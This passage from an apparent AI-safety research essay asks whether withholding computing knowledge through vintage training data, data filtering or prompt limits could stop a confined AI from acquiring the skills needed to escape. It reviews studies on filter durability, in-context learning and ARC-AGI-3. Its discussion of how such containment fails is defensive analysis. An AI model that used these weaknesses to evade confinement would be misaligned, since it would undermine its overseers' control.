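Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. They may be right, but this is one success chosen from many attempts, and a model that tends to copy the nearest example with small random changes would sometimes produce the minus sign by chance. Ciphers like this one are also ancient, so talkie could have known from its reading that decoding means shifting the letters back. Its only new step would then have been to express this in Python.

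The writer Robin Sloan (2026) points out in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* that a smart person from the 1930s could learn Python without any problem, and concludes that talkie can't, "not really". The conclusion fairly describes the results, but the person would presumably get a textbook, a computer and some months of practice, whereas talkie got a handful of functions and no chance to run its programs and correct them.

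### Leaks, bad scans and small size

A vintage model can learn about later events from any modern text left in its training data. Levine and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove documents that seemed too modern, but some later text got through, and talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter through a document with the wrong date or a modern introduction to an old book.

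Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested several vintage models for later knowledge by asking them about historical events and having a modern model grade the answers. The conversational version of talkie gave the right year and other correct details for 34.5 percent of the events before its cutoff, and for none of the 1,025 events after it. When the grader ignored the year, the figures were 53.3 and 0.9 percent. So talkie has some knowledge from after its cutoff, but knows little about well-known events from that period.

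Luo and colleagues also traced how information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into TypewriterLM, their own vintage model with a 1913 cutoff. Library catalogues sometimes date a journal by the year it began, so the filter had let in much later volumes of old journals. Long-running scientific journals are also likely places to find early articles about computers.

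Leaks of later text into the training data can't be why talkie programs so badly, since they could only have helped. They probably didn't cause its few successes either, because a misdated book is unlikely to contain Python.

Poor scans have the opposite effect. All of talkie's text came from paper, and software for reading scanned pages makes many mistakes. In one copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City became the "Emerald Cit4". For the same amount of computation, models trained on such text achieved only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer transcription software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which would spoil the experiment. The vintage models' training text was therefore lower in quality than their twins', as well as older.

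The wording of a test can put a vintage model at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues rewrote some questions from a modern English common-sense test in old-fashioned prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The score of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about 1.5 billion weights, fell from 48.2 to 41.2 percent, while talkie's stayed at around 52 percent. HumanEval's instructions are in modern technical English, so talkie may have failed some problems because it misunderstood the instructions.

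Size is the hardest limit to remove. On the original version of the common-sense test, talkie scored only one point higher than GPT-2 XL, although it has about eight times as many weights. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. In June, the project's official model list, talkie-lm, still had only 13-billion-weight models. *Chronologic* (2026), a September test of how well models represent the past, also used a talkie model of that size. The conversational version scored 22.6 on the test's knowledge questions, against 94.4 for Kimi K3.

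Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The K2 Team used 15.1 trillion tokens to pretrain its largest model. Since nobody can write more text from before 1931, a vintage model may never be a good stand-in for a frontier model ignorant of computers. Developers who wanted to train an ignorant AI would face a similar shortage, and would probably get a less capable system.

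### Rediscovering relativity

Researchers also want to know whether a vintage model could make a discovery that came after its cutoff. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens*, a feature in the German magazine Spektrum, calls relativity an acid test for AI. Arriving at relativity would be a harder test of premise 2 than the Python problems, because the model would have to invent an idea instead of learning one from examples.

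talkie can't take this test, because it has read physics up to 1930, by which time relativity and quantum mechanics were both established. (Its developers suggest later inventions instead, including the helicopter, photocopying and Turing's theoretical computing machine.) Michael Hla's project *Machina Mirabilis* uses a model called GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion weights and trained on text from before 1900. Both relativity and quantum theory are therefore new to it.

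GPT-1900 is too weak for a failure to mean much. When Luo and colleagues gave it difficult school science questions, most with four options, it got 23.9 percent right, about what guessing would achieve. A person who couldn't pass that test would be unlikely to discover relativity, so we learn little about whether a capable but ignorant learner could.

A success would also be hard to interpret. To teach GPT-1900 to follow instructions, its developers trained it on answers that a modern language model had written freely, and those answers could carry modern ideas even if they never mention Einstein. Leaks also matter more here than in the Python test, because a single footnote in a later edition could reveal the central idea.

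The tester's hindsight is another problem. By 1911 a well-read physicist could know about the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, Riemann's geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein's first theory of relativity. Someone who puts only those three in a prompt has already done much of the search, because the hard part was finding the relevant ideas among everything physicists knew. A convincing test would have to let the model choose its own problem and materials, or at least include many false leads.

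### What 100,000 transcripts added

The Python test gave talkie very little to learn from. Ricardo Olmedo, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems who publishes models as ricdomolm, gave it much more by fine-tuning the original talkie model on 100,000 transcripts of AI agents working on software problems. Olmedo trained the new model, *talkie-1930-coder*, to predict what the agents wrote, but not the computer's replies. As in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the model imitated an expert without acting itself during training.

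He then tested it on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported in software projects. The model had to navigate a project, edit the code and make the project's tests pass, which is much harder than writing a one-line function. Over five runs, it solved between 16 and 23 tasks per run, with an average of 20, or 4.48 percent.

The modern twin, given the same fine-tuning, solved 31, 23 and 23 tasks over three runs, an average of 5.75 percent, ricdomolm reports in *talkie-web-coder*. Its two weaker runs only equalled the vintage model's two best, so chance could explain much of the difference. The vintage models had been far behind on HumanEval, where the models had only a few examples. After fine-tuning on 100,000 transcripts, the vintage model solved almost four-fifths as many tasks as its twin, though the tests are too different for an exact comparison.

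Both scores are close to the bottom of the scale, so they don't show that reading about computers in pretraining makes little difference. In *mini-coder*, Olmedo (2025) had earlier applied a similar method to two small versions of Qwen 3, a modern open model, using 400,000 transcripts.

| Model | Weights | Transcripts | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930-coder | 13 billion | 100,000 | 4.48% |
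| talkie-web-coder | 13 billion | 100,000 | 5.75% |
| Qwen 3, before fine-tuning | 4 billion | None | 4.0% |
| mini-coder | 1.7 billion | 400,000 | 18.6% |
| mini-coder | 4 billion | 400,000 | 26.8% |

After fine-tuning, the vintage model scored about as well as the larger Qwen model had before fine-tuning. The smaller Qwen model, with about an eighth of talkie's weights, scored four times as high as the vintage model after fine-tuning. Some of that advantage may come from the extra transcripts, but the modern twin's low score suggests that much of it comes from better pretraining in general, not just from having read about computers.

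100,000 transcripts are a lot for a person to read, but probably little compared with talkie's pretraining. A person who read one every 15 minutes, 40 hours a week, would need about 12 years. If the transcripts were as long as those in Olmedo's earlier project, they came to about 1.4 billion tokens, or half a percent of talkie's pretraining data. After training on them, a model that began with no knowledge of computers could fix about one in 22 real software problems.

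Even occasional successes are useful, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues overcame a lack of successes with partial credit or easier puzzles, and imitation can do the same. Olmedo notes that the share of tasks a model solves at least once in many attempts indicates how much it could learn from practice. The Qwen model that solved 4.0 percent of tasks on a single attempt solved 25.1 percent at least once in 100 attempts. If talkie-1930-coder is similar, its developers could now train it further by letting it practise in a sandbox with no connection to the outside world.

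But talkie had transcripts of an expert to imitate. An AI kept ignorant of computers would not have such transcripts unless its developers supplied them. When talkie had only a few example functions, it managed only one-line programs and small edits.

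## Does removing a subject from the training data keep the skill out?

A vintage model's training data leaves out the whole modern world, so its failures could have many causes. Data filtering is a more practical way to limit what a model learns. Developers remove a chosen subject from the training data and keep everything else, so the model can be modern and capable but have little knowledge of that subject. If filtering works for escape-relevant skills, developers could build the bootstrapping barrier deliberately.

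Most researchers who study filtering want to make open-weight models safer. Anyone who downloads such a model can fine-tune it, so researchers measure how much further training it takes to teach the model what its developers withheld. That amount also shows how well filtering keeps a skill out.

### How a filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning about biological weapons. They targeted harmless facts from the same fields so they could test the models safely.

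Their full filter starts with a blocklist of terms that often appear in the unwanted texts. The researchers had a language model extract these terms from 24,453 scientific documents, and a program then searched all the training data for them. The program kept about 92 percent of the training documents because they contained too few of the terms to look suspicious.

The other 8 percent went to a classifier, a small language model that estimates how likely a document is to contain the unwanted material. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 198,000 labelled examples to distinguish a text about weaponizing a pathogen from an ordinary biology lesson. The program then removed every document that scored above a chosen threshold. Because the classifier processed only the suspicious documents, filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used to train the model.

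A filter can remove a harmless document (a false positive) or miss a relevant one (a false negative). Two numbers describe how often this happens:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant documents removed}}{\text{all documents removed}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant documents removed}}{\text{all relevant documents}}$$

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports 44 percent precision and 98 percent recall for this classifier. Suppose 10,000 documents in a million are about the withheld subject. A filter with those scores would remove 9,800 of them, along with about 12,500 harmless documents, and miss 200. In a training set of 500 million documents with the same proportions, it would miss 100,000. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these but also remove more harmless text.

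### What the filtered models could still do

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged.

A model could score 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge by always picking the longest of the four answers. The researchers therefore also used a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not decline.

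The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the withheld subject by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about it. Filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't teach the models the subject either, so ordinary further training may not undo a filter.

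However, 305 million tokens is about 0.06 percent of what the models had already been trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing this filter would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable texts. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing time is a minor obstacle and expect the texts to be harder to get. Their own texts came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

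Supplying the information in the prompt was easier still. The researchers had another language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then gave their own models each question with the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the result shows that the models could look up a fact, which is much easier than learning a field. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of texts on a chosen subject, made the models worse at using the abstracts. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers fine-tuned a model and also gave it the abstract.

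### Smaller pieces and larger models

A document about one subject can contain useful information about another. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in its English training documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens to try to remove medicine while keeping biology. In their most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a blank and didn't train the model to predict it.

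They measured the effect as a slowdown. If a filtered model needs computation *C* to reach a certain loss on medical text, and an unfiltered model needs only *C*′, the slowdown is

$$\frac{C}{C'}$$

For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times, and removing tokens caused one of more than 7,000 times. The token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. It scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly below normal on biology, and about normal on other subjects. When asked about bone cysts, a filtered model described them as a type of bacteria.

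The slowdown grew with model size, from 61 million weights upward. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in models of up to 5 billion weights. This is encouraging for developers who want a filtered model to lag further behind an unfiltered one, but Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the withheld subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms. Escape depends on absolute ability, because the confinement doesn't get stronger when the unfiltered model improves.

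Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from examples in its prompt.

### When the labels are wrong

All filtering depends on labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately introduced errors into their labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold helped, but it somewhat reduced performance on other subjects.

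Shilov and colleagues used knowledge localization to try to reduce the damage from wrong labels. They let the model learn the unwanted subject but steered that learning into a small part of the network, which they deleted after training. Text labelled as about the subject changed only this reserved part. When the model trained on text labelled as harmless, they switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learned to work without it. Text with no clear label could change the whole network, but once the reserved part had specialized, unlabelled text about the subject mostly changed that part.

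The test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabeled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled Spanish. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

In a more realistic test, they used localization to remove biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with one that had never lost it. Filtered models needed 85 to 92 million, and a model that had "unlearned" biology after training needed only 13 million. Localization was about as durable as filtering, but it preserved more of neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, for the same loss of biology.

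### Training a model to be bad at a subject

Filtering leaves a model untrained in a subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models against it. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 percent of the training tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they then took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the most medical documents they had removed. In simplified form, where θ is the weights and η the size of a step, the two kinds of step are

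$$\text{ordinary: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{kept}} \qquad \text{suppression: } \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta \nabla L_{\text{removed}}$$

The minus sign moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and the plus sign in the direction that raises it. The constant *c* sets the strength of the suppression.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical research papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions.

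| Weights | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression increased the amount of text needed to catch up more than twentyfold, with little damage to general performance. Larger models needed more text than smaller ones after suppression, but slightly less after document filtering alone. Every model still caught up, and Glarou and Jaggi call the amounts small. Assuming roughly three-quarters of a word per token, suppression raised the amount from about one novel to about twenty.

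These figures are far below the 85 million tokens or more that the filtered Wikipedia models needed, although those models were about the same size as the second-smallest here. The target here was probably easier, because Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages, so a filtered model could catch up with it on research papers partly by getting used to how they are written. Token counts are therefore useful for comparing methods within one experiment, but they don't measure how much text a model needs to learn a subject.

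### Why facts are easier to withhold than skills

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering training data can durably remove knowledge of a whole scientific or engineering field. Filtering has worked less well on simple tendencies, such as toxic language, and on some niche scientific topics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar pattern. Results also depend on the details. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

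O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation. A scientific fact is precise and appears in only a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the fact, although a model may still piece some facts together from scattered hints. Rudeness requires no precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost anywhere.

Skills are harder to classify because they usually combine specific facts with general methods. An experiment by Maiwald and colleagues helps to separate the two. They trained models on the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, leaving out proteins from viruses, and the models became worse at predicting viral sequences. When they withheld only some families of virus, performance fell mostly on those families, much as we would expect if the models were missing facts.

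The researchers also tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, which is closer to a skill. They fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its predictions for viral proteins improved too, closing 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33 percent on another. Training on permitted data had therefore recovered part of a skill that the filter was supposed to weaken. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so the missing sequences still mattered.

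Finding software faults probably overlaps even more with permitted work. Suppose a program sets aside space for a 20-character name and copies in whatever the user types. An ordinary programming course teaches students to check the length first, because a longer name could overwrite other data. A student who understands why can notice when the check is missing, and so find a fault that an attacker might use. To withhold this idea, developers would have to remove much of what lets a model program carefully.

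Some security knowledge consists of facts, such as the known faults in a particular version of an operating system. These facts appear in identifiable documents, which a filter could remove. Removing them would hinder a system that relied on published faults, but it would do much less to stop one that could read the operating system's code and find new ones.

### Has anyone filtered out hacking?

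Casper and colleagues say it is an open question how well filtering training data can limit harmful abilities, such as offensive hacking, that are closely intertwined with useful ones.

Roland and colleagues ran the closest experiment. They trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, scientific papers and computer code. They chose four subjects to withhold, with about 40 million tokens on each: virology, nuclear physics, a rarely used programming language, and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity material consisted of research papers, and ordinary code stayed in the training data. The researchers compared filtering with their own form of localization, which gives each subject a separate module that developers can switch on or off.

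Both methods made the models worse at predicting text on the withheld subjects and left general performance almost unchanged. When half the training data had no labels, localization did better. With the relevant modules off, the model predicted withheld text as well as an unfiltered model had after 60 percent of its training, compared with 85 percent for filtering. Much of predicting a research paper is just predicting English, so the 60 percent figure overstates how much the model still knew about the withheld subjects.

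This is weak evidence about hacking. The researchers averaged these results over the withheld subjects and measured only how well the models predicted text. They didn't test whether the models became worse at writing code or finding faults in it. A model could know little about the research literature on security and still notice a missing length check. Roland and colleagues themselves warn that when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly with any method.

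Some current filters are built for easier tasks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. Before using a security filter, developers who sell coding assistants would also need strong evidence that it didn't harm the model's ordinary programming ability.

### How much protection this gives a confined system

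These experiments support the weak claim that lack of experience makes a skill slower or more expensive to acquire. They count against the strong claim, because fine-tuning could restore what filtering had removed. Restoring the lost performance took less than $80 of computing time even for the largest of Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, which had 3 billion weights. The cost rose with model size, so it might be an obstacle for a much larger model.

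In all these tests, though, a person supplied the withheld material and retrained the model. A confined model does not have the material, and it cannot change its own weights unless its developers allow it. The effect of filtering could therefore last longer in a confined model than in one that anyone can download. To undo it, someone would have to introduce the subject through a new round of training, a search tool or a document in the prompt.

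In *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a LessWrong discussion of Roland and colleagues' method, someone asks whether removing knowledge will still help once models can work out what they are missing. One reply is that a model might have to read millions of tokens on the subject, which would take computation, and that developers could monitor what it reads. This is a reasonable defence for a subject like virology, because a confined model that repairs software doesn't need virology papers.

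Filtering the training data helps much less with software faults. Developers who want a confined AI to do useful programming have to give it code, and real code contains faults. Even if they filtered out every text about security, asking the AI to debug a large program would still give it practice at finding faults.

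## Can a model learn a new skill from its prompt alone?

Filtering limits what a model knows when its training ends. After that its weights stay fixed, but it can still learn from its context, which consists of the prompt, any documents or tool results that arrive later, and its own output. The filtered models in the biology experiments did this in a small way when they answered questions from an abstract, and so did talkie when it wrote one-line Python programs after seeing a few functions. If stronger models can learn much more this way, premise 3 of the barrier (that confinement withholds practice and knowledge) depends on everything the model reads and does after training.

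### How a network copies a pattern it has just seen

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts later tokens in a text than earlier ones. The score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means the model benefits more from what it has already read.

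Some researchers trace much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt to induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that completes repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

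Suppose a manual mentions "port 8022" and the word "port" comes up again some pages later. (We can treat "8022" as one token.) A head in an earlier layer has already added to each token a record of the token before it, so "8022" is marked as having followed "port". The induction head uses that record to find "8022" and raises the probability that it comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training.

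Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Those with more than one layer gained most of their in-context learning ability during a short phase early in training, when induction heads also formed. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement came at that time too. In small models, switching the heads off greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and the researchers call their overall case strong but not conclusive.

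*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a causal test on ordinary language models, which had to predict artificial sequences. With all their induction heads switched off, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and a model of 3 billion did much worse than it had with them on. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. Predicting artificial sequences is far simpler than learning a trade, though, and the larger model may well have other ways to learn from its context.

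The ability to learn from a prompt can therefore appear suddenly. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer and found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long. In the language models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads still formed early in training, so developers who confine a finished model should assume it can already learn from its prompt.

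### Learning a task or recognizing one

Copying "8022" is much simpler than acquiring a skill. Olsson and colleagues also saw induction heads complete patterns in which the earlier text only resembles the current text, which could be how a model follows worked examples. But a model that sees three French sentences with English translations, and then translates a fourth, probably already knew French and used the examples only to identify the task. If all in-context learning is like this, a prompt can only select a skill that the model learned in training.

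The difference is easy to see in a small case. Suppose a model has trained on just two tasks, doubling a number and tripling it. Its prompt now gives two examples of something else: 1 becomes 5, and 2 becomes 10. A model that only selects will weigh each task it knows by how well it fits the examples. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the two multipliers, its estimate of the right one is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, P(\text{examples} \mid w_i)}{\sum_i P(\text{examples} \mid w_i)}$$

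If answers typically contain random errors of about 1, tripling fits these examples about 270,000 times better than doubling. The model therefore chooses tripling and, given the input 3, answers 9. A model that had learned to fit a line would find the multiplier 5 and answer 15. Choosing between doubling and tripling is the best possible method if no other tasks ever occur, but otherwise it can give wrong answers with high confidence.

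In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) tested which kind of learner a transformer becomes. Each task was a hidden set of multipliers that the model had to infer from examples in its prompt. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in pretraining but kept total training at 128 million sequences.

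With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's errors closely matched those of the selecting formula. It did as well as possible on tasks from its training but couldn't solve new ones. With enough tasks, it could solve new ones, even though its training list was still finite, because it departed from the formula that was optimal for that list. In a smaller version of the model, the change came at about 2,900 (2^11.5) tasks. Above this task-diversity threshold, the model learned much as it would have if every training sequence had come from a fresh task. Training four times as long changed the pattern little.

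In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained transformers on mixtures of different families of mathematical functions. The models were good at identifying the family from the prompt, but they failed on functions outside the mixture.

These findings are compatible, because the unseen tasks that Raventós and colleagues used were new members of a familiar family. A transformer with varied enough training can work out a multiplier that wasn't in its training data, but that doesn't help it with a new kind of curve. Both experiments used small models and simple mathematics, and nobody knows how to count the tasks in a web-sized training set, so we can't calculate whether a frontier model is past its threshold for a given skill. We can at least consider how similar a new task is to familiar ones. For a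 model trained on years of technical support logs, a server with an unusual configuration is a new member of a very familiar family.

Lu and colleagues argued in 2024 that in-context learning accounts for most of the abilities researchers had described as emergent. If so, a larger model's scores on many tests rise together because it becomes better at using its prompt, not because it gains each skill separately. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a related experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who continued a model's pretraining in a new language. When the language of the training text changed abruptly, in-context learning collapsed almost completely within 2,000 steps. The model still learned to predict the new language, but abilities that would otherwise have emerged did not.

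Lu and colleagues' view is reassuring about a simple chatbot, because whoever controls the prompt can withhold any ability that depends on it. An agent on a long task is harder to control this way, since it produces most of its own context by running commands, reading the results and making notes.

### One grammar book

Machine Translation from One Book, a test published by Tanzer and colleagues in 2024, comes close to measuring whether a model can learn a whole skill from a single document. The task is to translate between English and Kalamang, an Indonesian language with almost no presence on the web. According to *SIEVE* (2026), the online material on Kalamang is essentially one grammar book.

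According to *Cartridges* (2025), the test supplies that book along with 375 Kalamang sentences and their English translations. A shortened version of about 50,000 tokens contains an overview chapter, a table of morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) and a list of words with translations. A version of about 100,000 tokens contains the chapters that seemed most useful for translation. With this material in the prompt, language models could translate a language they had hardly seen in training. They seemed to be like the woman who has read three books about lock-picking, except that they could use what they had read straight away.

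In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) checked which parts of the grammar book had helped. A grammar book explains rules and illustrates them with sentences in both languages. Almost all the improvement came from these sentences, and the researchers found no evidence that the models could make effective use of the explanations when translating. Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which the models had seen a little of in training. After some fine-tuning, an ordinary translation program did about as well as a language model with the grammar book.

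Aycock and colleagues dispute that the models studied the grammar and applied it, but not that the prompt made the models better at Kalamang. Matching new sentences against translated ones is a familiar kind of task, so the improvement is closer to learning a new multiplier than to learning a new kind of function.

Given this result, a reviewer who screens a confined model's documents only for explanations of a dangerous technique could miss worked examples, which might teach the model more. Technical documentation is full of such examples, in the form of sample commands and their output. Explanations may matter more for skills that involve more reasoning. Chinchilla, the language model that learned to run simple experiments, needed explanations or reasoning in its examples to cope with an unfamiliar case. A current model might also learn more from the grammar than Aycock and colleagues'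 2024 models did.

### Games with no instructions

In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, which led to a series of tests built to be unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the latest, a collection of simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

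The designers left out words, numbers and recognizable pictures so that general knowledge would be of little use. They also tried to make every game different, and judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game without preparation, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it.

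The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs. If a strong human player takes *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap for levels where it beats the human. An AI that takes twice as many actions gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 percent. This makes the test a fairly direct measure of how much experience a model needs before it becomes competent at something new.

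When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1 percent. The Foundation concluded that current models could reason only in fields where they already had plenty of knowledge, and that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were "still well outside our reach". But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 55 unpublished games in the standard test setup, and 99.9 percent in one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory.

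By November, Google and Anthropic also had models that scored above 97 percent. The table also includes scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and standard-setup scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the Foundation's end-of-year results.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Developer's memory tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
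| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra's two runs in September cost $26,098 and $18,817, or roughly $475 and $340 per game, and the cheaper run scored higher. Each game a human participant attempted cost about $13. But with the memory tools and its highest reasoning setting, the model needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels.

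Squaring the score exaggerates small differences between good players, but it didn't cause the rise. The testers stop a run when the model has used five times as many actions as a person typically does, so a model that finished every level just before the limit would still score about 4 percent. Models that scored below 1 percent were therefore finishing very few levels. ARC Prize found that a frontier model either failed to understand a game or, once it understood the rules, played about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to solve games with far more exploration than people need.

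Developers may have made these games more familiar to models since March by training them on similar ones. The Foundation suspects that something like this happened with the two earlier tests. When Gemini 3 took one of them, it used the test's standard colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't include the code. The unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones, so memorizing the public games wouldn't be enough. But a model that had practised on thousands of invented games might have crossed a threshold like the one Raventós and colleagues found. It would then be good at new games of this kind, and its score would be weaker evidence of how it would do on tasks unlike games.

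ARC Prize also points out that the games are closed and predictable. They have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Much of the real world is different, though a computer is more like these games than most real-world environments are.

### What memory adds

The two columns of scores differ mainly because of how much the model could remember. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past actions and brief notes about them, but it had to interpret the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest moves.

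Bigio and Sanders let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and had it summarize old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48 percent. The weights were the same in both runs, so the difference came entirely from what the model could remember.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with its predecessor's 7.8, which came from the standard setup. That is a fair objection to using the two scores to measure how much the model had improved. The article also reports that with OpenAI's memory tools, Astra scored 96.7 percent with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard setup at maximum effort. For a confined AI, this makes the setup more important, because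 a developer could greatly increase what an existing model can learn by giving it better memory, without training it.

The standard setup did, however, give models a form of memory. It let them carry forward notes of their own choosing, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 81.2 percent that way. GPT-6 Astra made up a shorthand in its notes to record where objects were and what to do next. In another trial, where it could write and run code in a sandbox, it built small programs for particular games. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to plan routes, another to predict the patrols, and then a third to check its predictions against what happened.

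### A confined learner that keeps notes

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system very close to a confined learner with a long memory. The system used an open model with 176 billion weights, which were never trained on the test games. It played the games in nine hours on a single graphics card, with no internet access. It tested its guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files that remained available when its context filled up. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder designed the system for these tests, so the score partly reflects his knowledge of what they required.

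This system got direct experience, in the strict sense, after its training ended, and its files served some of the same functions as weight changes during reinforcement learning. Confinement didn't prevent this, because the system was confined with the thing it was learning about.

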